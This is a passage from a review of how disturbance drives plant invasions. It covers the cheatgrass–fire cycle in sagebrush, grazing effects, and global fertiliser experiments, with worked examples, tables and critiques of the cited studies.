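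In sagebrush, the cycle begins in the bare ground between the shrubs. Fire does not easily cross these gaps, but cheatgrass fills them and dries out in early summer. Mahood, Balch and colleagues report in *Non-native grass invasion drives biodiversity loss after a single fire* that the chance of a fire starting and spreading depends on total plant cover rather than on annual grasses specifically. The invader therefore only has to connect the existing fuel and need not dominate the site before the first fire. The meta-analysis *Non-native plants exert strong but under-studied influence on fire dynamics* (2020) supports this first step, from invasion to fire, for non-native plants more generally.

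The fire kills the sagebrush, which cannot resprout and has to recolonise from the seed of unburned shrubs. Resources go unused for a while, so cheatgrass grows larger and sets more seed. Its straw the following year then carries the next fire. Each fire also leaves fewer shrubs nearby to supply seed, which slows the residents' recovery.

Estimates of how much sooner fires return differ widely. Chambers reports that in many parts of the region the interval between fires has fallen from about 60–110 years to as little as 3–5 years. Those figures come from a 1990 paper on Idaho's Snake River Plains. Mahood and colleagues cite estimates of the fire rotation, the time fires take to burn an area equal to the whole region. The estimates are 100–342 years in intact Wyoming big sagebrush, the type found on warm, dry ground, and 78 years where annuals dominate, although the rotation may be as short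 as 3–5 years in some places.

These averages have very different consequences for a shrub that needs time to mature. If fires struck at random, with a rotation of $F$ years, the chance that a patch would escape fire for the $T$ years it needs to recover would be

$$P = e^{-T/F}$$

On cooler, wetter sites, sagebrush may reach a mature size in as few as 15 years. The table compares that with a hypothetical slow site where it takes 50 years.

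| Fire rotation | Chance of 15 years without fire | Chance of 50 years without fire |
|---|---|---|
| 342 years | 96% | 86% |
| 100 years | 86% | 61% |
| 78 years | 83% | 53% |
| 4 years | 2% | Almost none |

A rotation of 4 years would eliminate sagebrush almost everywhere, while a rotation of 78 years would leave about half the patches unburned long enough for sagebrush to recover, even on the slow site. Real fires are not random, and land that cheatgrass already dominates is likely to burn repeatedly while other land does not burn, so much of the damage does not show in the average. Still, repeated fire cannot explain the loss of sagebrush on land that has burned only once and stayed invaded.

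### Land that burned only once

Mahood and colleagues looked for such land across 36,000 square kilometres of northern Nevada, keeping only areas that two satellite records both showed had burned once since 1984. They compared the plants on sites that had burned between 4 and 32 years earlier, along with unburned controls. If the native community recovers without another fire, sites with older fires should have had more native species and more perennial cover.

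Mahood and colleagues found that native diversity and the cover of perennial herbs were unrelated to time since fire, and that both were lower where annual grasses covered more ground. They concluded that competition from annual grasses will probably maintain the invaded community even if managers prevent further fires.

This kind of study compares sites that burned in different years instead of following the same sites for three decades, so other differences between the sites could hide a slow recovery. A site that burned in 1985 may have had a wetter spring after its fire than one that burned in 2010, or a different grazing history. The team reduced some of these differences by keeping to one soil texture and one type of sagebrush, and satellite estimates showed that most of the sites had been shrubland before they burned. Their results also apply only to warm, dry ground. They cite studies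 from cooler, wetter sites with many perennials, where cheatgrass could be abundant at first but native plants largely outcompeted it later.

In the removal experiment, the extra soil water lasted one growing season, but the invaded state has lasted up to 32 years on some of the Nevada sites. Recapture can explain the difference if cheatgrass is the plant that recaptures the resources. Once established, it is a resident that takes up resources returning native seedlings would need, so the opening closes to native species.

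*Invasion resistance and persistence* describes an experiment that tested this in both directions. The researchers twice removed above-ground growth from stands of cheatgrass and native grass, and over three years they sowed each kind of stand with seed from the other. Neither replaced the other. The native stands were mostly mature squirreltail, which could grow back from its roots, so cutting was a milder disturbance than the herbicide that Chambers and colleagues had used. The soils also differed in nitrogen and phosphorus from the start, which may have helped each community persist.

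Fire is also only one of the ways annual grasses take over sagebrush. Mahood and colleagues distinguish pulses, which are sudden disturbances such as fire, from presses, which are lasting pressures such as drought, livestock grazing and the invasion itself. (A pulse here is the disturbance, not the rise in resources that may follow it.) A press can weaken the perennials for decades, so that when a fire frees resources, few survivors are left to take them up. *Conditions favoring cheatgrass dominance of endangered sagebrush steppe ecosystems* identifies grazing as one such pressure. Large areas have also turned to annual grasses without burning, so the cycle between grass and fire speeds up a change that can happen without it.

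### Wildfire and prescribed fire

The Great Basin could be an unusual case, since cheatgrass burns so well and sagebrush recovers from fire so poorly. Alba, Skálová and colleagues (2015), in *Native and exotic plant species respond differently to wildfire and prescribed fire*, combined studies from around the world, most from the United States and Australia. They looked at composition (the richness or diversity of species) and performance (cover, density or biomass).

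| | After wildfire | After prescribed fire |
|---|---|---|
| Native composition | No effect | Increased within the first year |
| Native performance | Decreased | No effect on average |
| Exotic composition | Increased | No effect on average |
| Exotic performance | Increased | No effect on average |

Alba and colleagues found that exotic species gained after wildfire at every time scale they examined, from less than a year onward. In some habitats, including arid shrublands, which include sagebrush, exotics gained and natives declined. Exotics also increased after wildfire in temperate forests and heathlands, and they almost never responded negatively in any habitat.

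In the meta-analysis, wildfire helped newcomers but prescribed fire did not, which suggests that burning plants is not enough by itself to create an opening. The difference fits the view that an opening depends on how much of the resident plants' resource uptake survives. Managers usually try to burn under mild conditions, and a wildfire may kill plants that a cooler fire would spare. But managers also choose where to burn, and they may avoid land that is already full of exotics. Wildfires don't strike sites at random either, so the meta-analysis cannot separate the effect of the kind of fire from the effect of the kind of place. Most of the studies it combined were also short, which makes the long-term comparison less certain.

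Prescribed fire can be unsafe at a particular site even if it has no effect on average. In the Shoshone canyon, cheatgrass cover rose after prescribed burning at the lowest elevation. Alba and colleagues also found that effects varied markedly among sites, and they recommend assessing each site locally.

A well-timed fire harms some exotic species. *Fire season and drought influence fire effects on invasive grasses*, a meta-analysis of six related species, suggests that prescribed burning in dry periods may selectively suppress invasive bluestems. Drought before the fire increased the damage to these grasses, while the amount of fuel had no detectable effect. A newcomer can use the resources a fire frees only if it, or its seed, survives in good enough condition.

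### Trying to close the opening

Where enough perennials survive, protecting them so they can take the resources back may be the most reliable measure. Condon and colleagues recommend removing trees only on productive sites that still have enough perennial herbs. Restoration is harder where cheatgrass already dominates, and managers there have tried to reduce the resources it uses or sow a competing plant.

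Cheatgrass grows quickly when it has plenty of nitrogen, so reducing the supply was an obvious way to try to control it. One method is to spread sugar on the ground. Soil microbes multiply as they consume it and lock up nitrogen that plants would otherwise absorb. Jones, Chambers and colleagues (2015) report in *The role of resource limitation in restoration of sagebrush ecosystems* that earlier sugar trials reduced cheatgrass, but usually too briefly to control it. They tested burning the grass every year, which they hoped would work for longer. Each fire might release some of the nitrogen in the plants and litter into the air, gradually depleting the soil's supply.

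The researchers worked for five years at two former sagebrush sites in northern Nevada that cheatgrass had taken over. They burned some plots every September, up to four times, and left others unburned. After the fires, they sowed some of the burned plots with cheatgrass and others with common wheat, another annual that grows at much the same time. In a companion experiment, they raked away the litter once before starting.

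Burning did not deprive the cheatgrass of nitrogen. Available nitrogen on the burned plots never fell below its level before the first fire, and in winter it was higher than on unburned plots. The fires were probably too cool to deplete it, with flames averaging 172°C and the soil surface reaching about 66°C. A fire fed by cheatgrass can keep supplying nitrogen to the plants that come up after it, at least over four years.

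The plots that Jones and colleagues burned and sowed with wheat generally had the least cheatgrass, though their soil held about as much nitrogen as the other plots. The team thinks that the wheat competed for water or other nutrients and that sowing it disturbed the litter. Cutting furrows to sow the wheat is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because plots sown with cheatgrass also had furrows, although shallower ones.

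Removing the litter also reduced cheatgrass. Litter traps seed and shelters seedlings, and removing it barely changed soil nitrogen. Both successful treatments therefore worked mostly by means other than reducing nitrogen, which was the experiment's aim. Over the five years, cheatgrass was most strongly associated with rainfall and winter temperatures, which managers can't control.

Where wheat thinned the cheatgrass, the surviving cheatgrass plants tended to be larger and to carry more seed each, as expected when fewer plants share the same ground. The total seed crop was still usually smaller, but a few large survivors could rebuild the population if the competition stopped. The team sowed wheat again every autumn, so the experiment doesn't show how long the wheat's effect would last without resowing.

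For this reason Jones and colleagues treat wheat as preparation for native species. Managers can sow it for one season to suppress cheatgrass, then sow natives the following year. The natives still need a wet enough year to survive as seedlings, the stage at which squirreltail competes worst. By 2008 the annual cost of restoring sagebrush had passed $19 million, according to Chambers, and dry areas remained extremely difficult to restore once annual weeds had replaced the shrubs.

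## Grazing and changed disturbance regimes, 2012 to 2026

The sagebrush research explains how fire helps one grass in one region. Many ecologists believed more broadly that disturbance makes invasion more likely. Moles and colleagues (2012), in *Invasions*, counted this among the ideas their field had accepted without adequate testing, and checked it with data from 200 sites in eight countries. They compared two predictors: the disturbance a site receives now, and how far its present disturbance regime differs from its historic one.

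To add up grazing by different animals, they used dry sheep equivalents, a unit from Australian farming. One equivalent is the feed a sheep needs to keep its weight when it is neither pregnant nor producing milk. A cow eats about as much as eight such sheep, though the figure varies with her size and whether she has a calf. By that measure, 50 cows graze a 100-hectare paddock as heavily as 400 dry sheep would, at 4 dry sheep equivalents per hectare. The unit measures only how much animals eat, so it leaves out trampling and doesn't distinguish a month of hard grazing in spring from the same total spread over a year.

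Three invented sites show how the two predictors can disagree. The figures are dry sheep equivalents per hectare.

| Site | Historic grazing | Present grazing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain that wild herds once grazed, now under cattle | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Island without large grazers until farmers brought sheep | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Former grazing land inside a fence | 4 | 0 | −4 |

If disturbance itself lets newcomers in, the plain and the island should be equally invaded, and the fenced land should be invaded least. If a change in the disturbance regime matters more, whether disturbance increases or decreases, the plain should have the fewest newcomers.

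Moles and colleagues found that neither disturbance nor change in disturbance regime predicted invasion well alone. They measured invasion as the share of plant cover, or of species, that introduced plants contributed. Each predictor explained less than 7% of the variation between sites ($R^2$). Change of regime was still significantly better, explaining about twice as much as disturbance, so disturbance explained roughly 3.5% or less. Historic regimes are harder to know than present ones, since nobody counted the wild herds at most sites, and errors in estimating them could hide part of a real relationship.

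### Why stopping a disturbance can also help newcomers

Plants can usually survive the disturbances that are ordinary at their site, such as fire on a prairie that burns every few years. *Improving species status assessments under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* similarly describes grasslands in the southeastern United States as dependent on fire, floods, storms and grazing animals. Changing these disturbances can expose native species to conditions they did not evolve under.

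A new kind of disturbance may therefore leave a community open to invaders for longer than a familiar one that destroys the same biomass. Sheep on the invented island would eat plants that had never needed to regrow after grazing. If those plants recovered slowly, invaders would have a long time to establish, as Davis and colleagues predicted for any case where released resources take a long time to be recaptured.

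Fire suppression changes disturbance in the other direction. On the Great Plains of North America, frequent fires, some of them set by Indigenous people, kept grassland open for thousands of years. *Effects of woody plant encroachment on abundance of multiple tick species* describes how trees, including the native eastern redcedar, spread into the grassland where people suppressed fire. Detailed fire histories support this account at some of the study's sites. At others, the researchers inferred the absence of fire from the presence of the trees, so those sites are not independent evidence for it.

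The resource theory explains this case less easily. When fires stop, the resident grasses keep more of their leaves and roots, so they should, if anything, take up more resources. Redcedar seedlings benefit mainly because fire no longer kills them. This fits Johnstone's idea that invasion follows the removal of a barrier, and resembles the spread of tor-grass at Buxton after management stopped.

*Invasion triangle* suggests that a changed regime could still act through resources, by altering which species live at a site and how stable the community is, and so leaving more resources unused. For example, plants that need fire to reproduce might die out faster than others replace them. That could take decades, though, whereas a tree seedling benefits the first time an expected fire doesn't occur. The fact that regime change is the better predictor therefore only partly supports the resource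 theory.

### Disturbances compared, and natives compared with exotics

The average effect of disturbance can be weak even when particular types of disturbance have strong effects. *Non-native plant species benefit from disturbance* (Jauni, Gripenberg and Ramula, 2015), a meta-analysis, found that non-native plants were more diverse and more abundant on disturbed sites than on undisturbed ones. Grazing and human disturbance increased both more than the other types examined. Habitat, study length and whether the study was an experiment also mattered, but these varied with the type of disturbance. If most grazing studies came from grassland and most fire studies from forest, for instance, an apparent difference between grazing and fire might be a difference between grassland and forest.

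The diversity and abundance of native plants did not differ between disturbed and undisturbed sites. This result can still fit the view of Davis and colleagues that native and exotic newcomers enter by the same processes, so that freed resources should help both, because the comparison also counts native residents that the disturbance killed. Suppose grazing eliminates five native species from a meadow and lets in five other natives and three exotics. The number of native species stays the same and the number of exotics rises by three, even though the native newcomers did at least as well as the exotic ones. A fair test would compare only natives and exotics that were absent at the start. Jauni and colleagues also limit their conclusion, saying that disturbance benefits non-natives at least when those species are already present, which is a later stage than entry.

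People may also have selected exotic plants that are suited to disturbed ground. *Exploring the complex pre-adaptations of invasive plants to anthropogenic disturbance* (2024) reviews theories that invasive plants succeed because of their long history with humans. A weed that grew in ploughed fields for thousands of years may also grow well in ploughed fields overseas. The review still describes disturbance as one of the main drivers of plant invasions worldwide, and cites evidence that even moderate human disturbance can help invasive plants.

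Ibáñez, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing vulnerability and resistance to plant invasions*, compared disturbance with other explanations for invasion. They collected 506 observations from 214 publications, each comparing a more invaded and a less invaded example of the same plant community. They sorted the proposed causes into six groups: disturbance, more resources, fewer resources, weak competition from resident plants, a lack of natural enemies, and differences in the supply of invasive and native seeds. Disturbance was the most common, with 205 observations. Only 189 of the 506 included data on how native plants performed.

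They calculated the size of each effect as

$$ES = \frac{\text{performance at high invasion} - \text{performance at low invasion}}{\text{average performance}}$$

If an invader covers 60% of the heavily invaded site and 20% of the other, its effect size is 40/40 = 1. If native species cover 30% and 50% of the same sites, their effect size is −20/40 = −0.5.

Invaders gained strongly when resources increased, while natives varied in their response. Invaders significantly outperformed natives when light or nutrients increased, as Davis and colleagues would expect if residents are slow to use the extra supply. Native performance declined significantly only where researchers attributed invasion to seed supply or to weak competition from residents. Natives' overall response to disturbance was neutral to positive, and invaders outperformed them only when human activity caused the disturbance. Ibáñez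 and colleagues count both pollution and trampling as human disturbance, so the category may combine disturbances that add resources with ones that destroy biomass.

Less water also favoured invaders over natives in a few cases, which seems to contradict the resource theory. This result is hard to interpret because the synthesis defines the "high" site as the one with more invaders, so the invaders' effect size is always positive. A drought that kept invaders out would not appear as a negative effect of drought. The synthesis can therefore show what accompanied invasions in the studies, but not how likely a drought or a disturbance is to lead to one.

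In 16% of the records, invaders were more dominant where disturbance was lacking, so Ibáñez and colleagues separately compared disturbed and undisturbed communities. Both invaders and natives tended to respond positively to disturbance, though responses varied widely. In wetlands, however, disturbance strongly harmed native plants, possibly because it altered the flow of water and the nutrients that wetlands collect from surrounding land.

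### How cattle weaken sagebrush

Studying one kind of vegetation makes it easier to trace the steps between a disturbance and an invasion. Reisner, Grace and colleagues (2013), in *Conditions favouring Bromus tectorum dominance of endangered sagebrush steppe ecosystems*, measured grazing intensity, soil texture, plant cover and the gaps between perennial plants at 75 sites in the Great Basin. They also recorded biological soil crusts, which are thin surface layers of organisms such as cyanobacteria, lichens and mosses. They listed likely causal links in advance, then used a statistical model to estimate the importance of each.

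Cheatgrass was less dominant where bunchgrasses were abundant, apparently because bunchgrasses kept the gaps between plants small and separate. Soil crusts seemed to limit cheatgrass within those gaps. Where cattle grazing was heavier, there were fewer bunchgrasses and a different mix of their species, the gaps were more connected, and there was less soil crust, which cattle break by trampling. Reisner and colleagues concluded that reducing cumulative grazing may be one of the most effective ways to restore resistance to cheatgrass.

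The loss of bunchgrasses fits the resource theory because it reduces the uptake of water and nitrogen. The loss of crusts may work differently. In a greenhouse experiment reported in *Effect of biological soil crusts on seed germination and growth*, an intact crust of cyanobacteria reduced the germination of an exotic annual grass. Cattle could therefore help an invader by breaking the crust, even if the soil held no more unused water or nitrogen than before.

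Cheatgrass can suppress bunchgrasses as well as benefit from their absence, and a survey like the 75-site study can't easily separate the two effects. Condon and Pyke (2018), in *Fire and grazing influence site resistance to Bromus tectorum*, found a related pattern in 99 plots, some of which had burned 12 to 23 years earlier. Great Basin Fire Science's summary, *Fire and grazing influence site resistance to cheatgrass invasion*, reports that resistance after fire was greater where bunchgrasses and mosses had recovered, and that cheatgrass cover rose with evidence of grazing. Evidence of grazing was also stronger on burned plots, so grazing and fire overlapped.

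*Prefire grazing by cattle increases postfire resistance to exotic annual grass* reports that moderate grazing before a fire reduced cheatgrass invasion afterwards for more than two decades, while land without cattle changed to an invaded state. The likely reason is that grazing altered the fuel, so the fire heated the plants less. Cattle are exotic animals there, and the study treats their grazing as outside the historic regime, so the result is a counterexample to the rule that any change of regime favours invaders. It may still agree with the 75-site study on the importance of surviving residents, because long, heavy grazing can remove the bunchgrasses, whereas moderate grazing may protect them from a hotter fire.

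Grazing can also favour exotic plants just because they tolerate it better than natives do. *California annual grass invaders* describes an experiment that grew native and exotic species separately and together. Without grazing, the exotics had no advantage. Natives made up 59% of the biomass in the mixtures, which was not significantly different from an equal share. Grazing reduced the biomass and seed production of both groups, but it harmed exotic annuals less, even in single-species plots. Those plots had no other species to leave resources unused, so the smaller loss must come from the plants' own response to grazing.

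Another Californian experiment, in *Evaluating Ecosystem Services Provided by Non-Native Species*, offers some evidence that grazing also reduces uptake. In planted native vegetation, native plants covered an average of 57% of the ground without grazing, about 22% under medium grazing and about 17% under high grazing. Exotic forbs that had not been planted replaced most of the lost native cover. Production of fine roots, which absorb water and nutrients, fell by 11% under medium grazing and 44% under high grazing. In vegetation made up of non-native weeds, it rose by 40% and 160%. Grazing may therefore open native vegetation to invaders while making the vegetation that replaces it better able to keep other plants out, though root growth is only an indirect measure of uptake.

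### The dryland survey of 2026

Davis and colleagues' fifth prediction was that introduced grazing animals would make communities easier to invade, particularly on nutrient-rich ground. The widest recent evidence on this comes from Rahmanian, Eisenhauer and colleagues (2026), in *Abiotic and biotic controls of non-native perennial plant success in drylands*. They surveyed 98 sites in 25 countries and found 41 non-native perennial species at 31 of them.

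Both the number and the cover of non-native species rose with grazing pressure. There were also more non-native species under conditions associated with fertile soil and faster decomposition, which tended to occur in less arid places. Rahmanian and colleagues conclude that non-native plants succeed when heavy grazing coincides with plentiful resources. idw's *Intensive Grazing and Soil Fertility Favour the Growth of Non-native Plants* (2026), a notice from a German science news service, adds that these plants tended to be larger than natives and generally occurred in small quantities.

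This agrees well with the prediction, but fertile soil is evidence of a large supply of resources, not of how much the resident species leave unused. The survey also covered only perennials, not annuals such as cheatgrass. Both measures of non-native success were lower where there were more native species, as Elton would have expected, though which caused which is as uncertain as in earlier surveys. Ibáñez and colleagues had found no correlation between the number of native species and the size of the effects in their data.

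A smaller study in East Africa found that the effect of livestock depended on the soil. In *Livestock grazing boosts plant diversity in the Greater Serengeti–Mara Ecosystem* (2026), livestock increased the number of non-native species on soils derived from granite but not on hardpan, a dense, compacted soil. However, only four of the 18 sites were on hardpan, and the researchers found just eight non-native species across all sites.

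Disturbance can also determine which newcomers succeed. Many plants depend on mycorrhizal fungi, which supply nutrients to their roots in return for sugars. *Mycorrhizal strategy of non-native plants varies with biome and disturbance* (2026) reports that where disturbance was high, non-native plants were more likely than natives to do without such fungi. Disturbance can damage these fungi, which spread slowly, so a plant that needs them may fail on bare, well-lit ground where another newcomer thrives. Counting all non-native species together could hide this difference.

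### Whether weak correlations refute the resource theory

The theory of Davis and colleagues is about unused resources. The 200-site comparison measured neither those resources nor how many seeds arrived, so its $R^2$ could be very low even if the theory were exactly right.

Suppose a survey covers 100 disturbed sites and 100 undisturbed ones. Disturbance opens 60 of the disturbed sites, and other events, such as wet years and plant diseases, open 30 of the undisturbed ones. Seeds reach one-third of the open sites in each group, and a newcomer establishes at each of those sites.

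| | Sites | Open | Invaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| Undisturbed | 100 | 30 | 10 |

Disturbance doubles the chance of invasion, but if we score both as 0 or 1 at each site, their correlation is about 0.14 and $R^2$ is about 2%. A researcher who also knew which sites were open and which had received seeds could predict every invasion. A low $R^2$ therefore means that disturbance alone predicts invasion poorly at individual sites, but it doesn't mean that disturbance has little effect.

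Real surveys have other sources of variation. *Drivers of Bromus tectorum Abundance in the Western North American Sagebrush Steppe*, which sampled 555 sites, found that climate strongly influenced cheatgrass. As in the surveys before 2000, it is usually unknown when each newcomer got in.

Seed supply is difficult to separate from disturbance, even in a detailed survey. *Ecological features facilitating spread of alien plants along Mediterranean mountain roads* (2024) identified soil disturbance as the most important factor for the cover of alien plants, ahead of distance from the road. Since seeds spread along roads, this suggests that disturbance matters in addition to seed supply. But the disturbance score for each plot was based on the kinds of plants growing there. If alien plants contributed to that score, part of the relationship would be circular.

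Some invasions also occur without any obvious disturbance. *Vegetation change over seven years* describes the spread of *Ventenata dubia*, an exotic annual grass, through a protected prairie in the Pacific Northwest. It became the third most abundant species in the moister part of the prairie, although there had been no fire, heavy grazing or known ploughing. Perhaps wet years left water that the resident plants did not use. Perhaps *Ventenata* can also enter closed vegetation, in which case it is an exception to the theory. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

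Weak correlations rule out using disturbance as a general substitute for resource availability, but they leave open how availability relates to invasion, so they do not support the theory either. A survey could count against the theory only if researchers sowed the same number of seeds of several species suited to the climate at every site, every year. They would also have to measure, through each season, light near the ground, the supply of water and nutrients, and the resident plants' uptake of both. A single reading of soil nitrate would not be enough, because roots may absorb a large supply as fast as it arrives, leaving little in the soil.

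The theory would be in serious doubt if, across many kinds of vegetation, seeds established no more often where and when the most resources were unused. It would also be in doubt if grazing or digging helped newcomers as much where it freed no limiting resource as where it freed a great deal. If a change in disturbance regime still predicted establishment after researchers accounted for unused resources and the time residents took to recapture them, broken crusts, tolerance of grazing or the absence of lethal fires would better explain that part of the effect.

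## Nutrient addition worldwide and who gains from it, 2015 to 2026

Fire, grazing and fertiliser make resources available that can benefit residents as well as newcomers. Davis and colleagues argued that native and exotic species colonise by the same processes. If so, an opening should favour whichever species respond fastest. In many studies, though, exotics gain more than natives. Being exotic may itself be an advantage, or the exotic species at these sites may include more fast-growing ones.

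A site can be open to a newcomer without giving it any advantage over the residents. While unused resources are plentiful, plants compete little and each population can grow at close to its own maximum rate. The ratio of newcomer to resident biomass at the end of an invasion window is then

$$\frac{N_T}{R_T} = \frac{N_0}{R_0}\,e^{(r_N - r_R)T}$$

$N_0$ and $R_0$ are the starting biomass of the newcomer and the residents, $N_T$ and $R_T$ are their final biomass, $r_N$ and $r_R$ are their growth rates, and $T$ is the length of the window. In an invented example, 1 g of a newcomer grows among 20 g of residents for five weeks, so it starts with about 5% of the biomass.

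| Growth each week | Newcomer after five weeks | Residents after five weeks | Newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer doubles, residents grow by half | 32 g | 152 g | 17% |
| Newcomer grows by half, residents double | 7.6 g | 640 g | 1% |

When the residents grow faster, the newcomer's biomass still increases more than sevenfold, but its share falls. A longer window would not increase that share, because a larger $T$ only magnifies the difference between the growth rates.

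### Fertiliser and fences in 64 grasslands

*Plant species' origin predicts dominance and response to nutrient enrichment and herbivores* (Seabloom, 2015) compared the abundance of native and exotic plants at 64 grasslands in 13 countries, including some where researchers added nutrients and excluded grazing animals. The study is part of the Nutrient Network, a group of ecologists who run the same experiment in grasslands around the world. *Nutrient addition drives declines in grassland species richness* (Muehleisen, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes the network's treatments, which are applied to plots of 5 by 5 metres. Fully fertilised plots receive 10 g each of nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium per square metre (100 kg per hectare) every year, plus a single dose of other nutrients at the start.

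Added nutrients increased the cover and number of exotic species and reduced the cover and diversity of native ones. Native and exotic species also responded differently when the team excluded grazing animals. Across the grasslands, exotic species were six times as likely as native species to dominate. Seabloom concluded that a species' origin matters to how it functions in a community, and that nutrient pollution will make exotic species more dominant in grasslands.

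The sixfold difference applies to species already growing in the grasslands, so it leaves out exotics that arrived and failed. Suppose people introduce 100 exotic species to a region, 25 survive, and three of the survivors (12%) become dominant. If two of the region's 100 native species dominate, the surviving exotics are six times as likely as natives to do so, but all the introduced species, including those that failed, are only 1.5 times as likely. Part of the sixfold difference could therefore come from the early failure of weak exotics.

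That objection does not apply to the fertiliser results, which compare treated and untreated plots. They are good evidence that extra nutrients favoured the exotics in these grasslands, but weaker evidence for the role of fluctuation, because fertilising every year also raises the total supply. Unused nitrogen does not harm a plant, so the natives probably declined because of taller growth and deeper shade.

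### Gains and losses over a decade

Later work from the Nutrient Network supports the greater loss of native species but is less clear about a gain in non-native ones. In *Local nutrient addition drives plant diversity losses but not biotic homogenization* (2025), Chen, Blowes and colleagues analysed 72 grasslands on six continents after four years of treatment, and some after up to 14. Within a square metre, fertiliser reduced the number of native species by 10% more than the number of non-native species. It also reduced the number of non-native species, whereas Seabloom had found an increase.

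The two studies cover different sets of sites and lengths of time. Perhaps some exotic species entered soon after fertilising began and later disappeared as the vegetation grew denser. The number of exotic species can also fall while exotic cover rises, if one or two exotic species crowd out the others.

If the same few fast-growing species took over every fertilised plot, the plots would become more alike. Chen and colleagues tested for this by comparing the loss of species in single plots with the loss across three plots at the same site. They calculated

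$$\Delta\beta = \Delta\gamma - \overline{\Delta\alpha}$$

where $\overline{\Delta\alpha}$ is the average change in the number of species per plot and $\Delta\gamma$ is the change in the total across the three, both as logarithms of the ratio of fertilised to unfertilised. A negative $\Delta\beta$ means that the plots have become more similar. The average was 0.03, with a 95% credible interval from −0.02 to 0.08, so there was no clear change. It was also close to zero for natives and non-natives separately. This makes a takeover by the same few species at each site unlikely, but the comparison does not extend to grasslands far apart, which could still be gaining the same exotics.

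Muehleisen and colleagues examined how species came and went at 30 of the network's sites over 8 to 10 years. Even without fertiliser, plots lost 30–35% of their initial species and gained about as many new ones at least once during the decade. The number of species can therefore stay steady while many species arrive and disappear.

Fertiliser mainly increased species losses. It also somewhat reduced gains, and native species, perennials and forbs accounted for a disproportionate share of both effects. The decline in gains levelled off within five years, but the extra losses continued throughout the decade. The added nutrients did not keep these plots open to new species in general, which is consistent with the resident plants taking up the extra supply and leaving less light near the ground.

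However, this method would miss much of the invasion that Davis and colleagues predicted. Muehleisen and colleagues counted a species as original if it was present before treatment or in the first year of treatment, so a species that entered within months of the first fertilising would count as original, even though the theory predicts the most invasion at that time.

Shade seems to affect some groups of plants more than others. *Forb diversity globally is harmed by nutrient enrichment but can be rescued*, a 2025 analysis of 94 sites, reports that nutrients, particularly nitrogen, reduced forb cover and the number of forb species, and that heavy grazing could offset the damage. Grazers create openings, but they also remove tall leaves, so they may help the small plants already in a fertilised meadow. The researchers found no support for their expectation that damage would be smaller in dry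 climates, where a shortage of water should limit competition with grasses.

The effects can also outlast the fertiliser. Researchers at Cedar Creek in Minnesota began adding nitrogen to grassland plots in 1982, at rates of up to 272 kg per hectare a year, and later stopped treating some of them. *Prolonged Nutrient Enrichment Slows the Recovery of Biodiversity and Productivity* (2026) reports that plots enriched for longer recovered more slowly after treatment stopped. A native species that had disappeared from a plot would have to return as a newcomer among established plants.

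### Montana and La Pampa

To explain why exotics gain, ecologists need to know how open a site is and which species are available to colonise it. In *The fluctuating resource hypothesis explains invasibility, but not exotic advantage following disturbance*, Pearson, Ortega and colleagues (2018) studied both in dry grasslands in western Montana and La Pampa, Argentina. Native perennial bunchgrasses dominate both regions. Exotics made up about 27% of plant cover in Montana and 2% in La Pampa.

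The team used nine sites in Montana and ten in La Pampa. At each site they dug up the vegetation on some one-metre-square plots, left others intact, and sowed half the plots of each kind with exotic seed. They used 19 exotic species in Montana and 20 in La Pampa, with six in common. As at Buxton, sowing controlled for seed supply. To measure invasibility, the team counted the sown plants that established and subtracted the average number of plants of the same species that came up without sowing.

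Digging made both grasslands easier to invade. More than three times as many sown plants established in Montana as in La Pampa, and the difference remained when the team compared only the six shared species. The table below gives native cover as an index, with undisturbed plots in La Pampa set at 100.

| | Montana | La Pampa |
|---|---|---|
| Native cover without digging | 70 | 100 |
| Native cover in the first year after digging | 14 | 44 |
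| Native cover back to the undisturbed level | Not within four years | By the second year |

Montana had 90% more native species per undisturbed plot than La Pampa, so having more species did not make it harder to invade. Soil nitrate was 120% higher in Montana, and digging raised it by about 180% overall. Across all plots, more exotics established where nitrate was higher and native cover was lower. Native cover was the best predictor, probably because it reflects how much of the resources the resident plants take up.

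These results support several of Davis and colleagues' predictions, especially that disturbance and slow recapture favour invasion. Support for their prediction about productivity is weaker. Pearson and colleagues estimated productivity from native cover on undisturbed plots, which makes it hard to separate productivity from the residents' uptake. The two regions also differ in other ways, such as climate. La Pampa gets about twice as much rain and has milder winters, and either could help its grasses recover.

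### Why exotic annuals gained most

The plots without sown seed showed which species would colonise on their own. In Montana, the natives' share of plant cover fell from 93% to 50% after digging. Exotic annuals accounted for most of the non-natives' gain, and the change was still visible four years later. In La Pampa, digging did not significantly change exotic cover in any year.

Pearson and colleagues argue that the theory of fluctuating resources explains how much colonisation occurred but not why exotics benefited more than natives in Montana. They propose that the available exotic species already included more plants suited to disturbed ground. At least 70% of the exotic species in each region were annuals, compared with fewer than 40% of the native species.

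This difference could give exotics an advantage even if every annual had the same chance of colonising. Suppose a region has 100 native species, of which 35 are annuals, and 100 exotic species, of which 70 are annuals. If digging lets in 20% of the annuals in each group, seven native and 14 exotic species colonise, even though being exotic doesn't help any individual species.

But in Montana the exotic annuals still responded more strongly after Pearson and colleagues accounted for the number of species responding. They suggest that exotics may have faced stronger selection for fast growth in their home ranges, or people may have bred some of them for it. People may also have spread more of their seed. The team did not measure the natural seed supply on the unsown plots, so seed numbers could explain some of the difference.

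The argument about available species is compatible with most of the original theory, because Davis and colleagues did not claim that each region has equally fast native and exotic species. The evidence against the theory would be stronger if exotics still did better than natives with the same traits and the same number of seeds.

Exotic annuals were also common among the species in La Pampa, but they gained little there. The native perennials grew back quickly and took up the resources before annuals, native or exotic, could benefit much. Montana's perennials are better at enduring harsh conditions than at growing back quickly. The presence of fast-growing exotics therefore seems to have mattered only where the resident plants regrew slowly enough for the exotics to use the resources.

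*Why does disturbance commonly favor exotic plants over their native counterparts?* (Pearson 2023) added Turkey, where the test species are native, to a later experiment with 34 species that also covered Montana and La Pampa. Disturbance greatly increased their establishment in all three regions. Since it helped them in their native range too, moving abroad cannot be the only source of their advantage.

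Pearson also compared the proportion of ruderals, counting only annuals and biennials. The proportion was higher in the home region than among the native species of Montana and La Pampa, and higher still among the exotics that had reached those two regions. This suggests that transport or early establishment had selected for ruderals. The Montana and La Pampa fieldwork dates from the same years as the fieldwork in the 2018 paper, so the two studies probably share some data.

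### When one invader helps others

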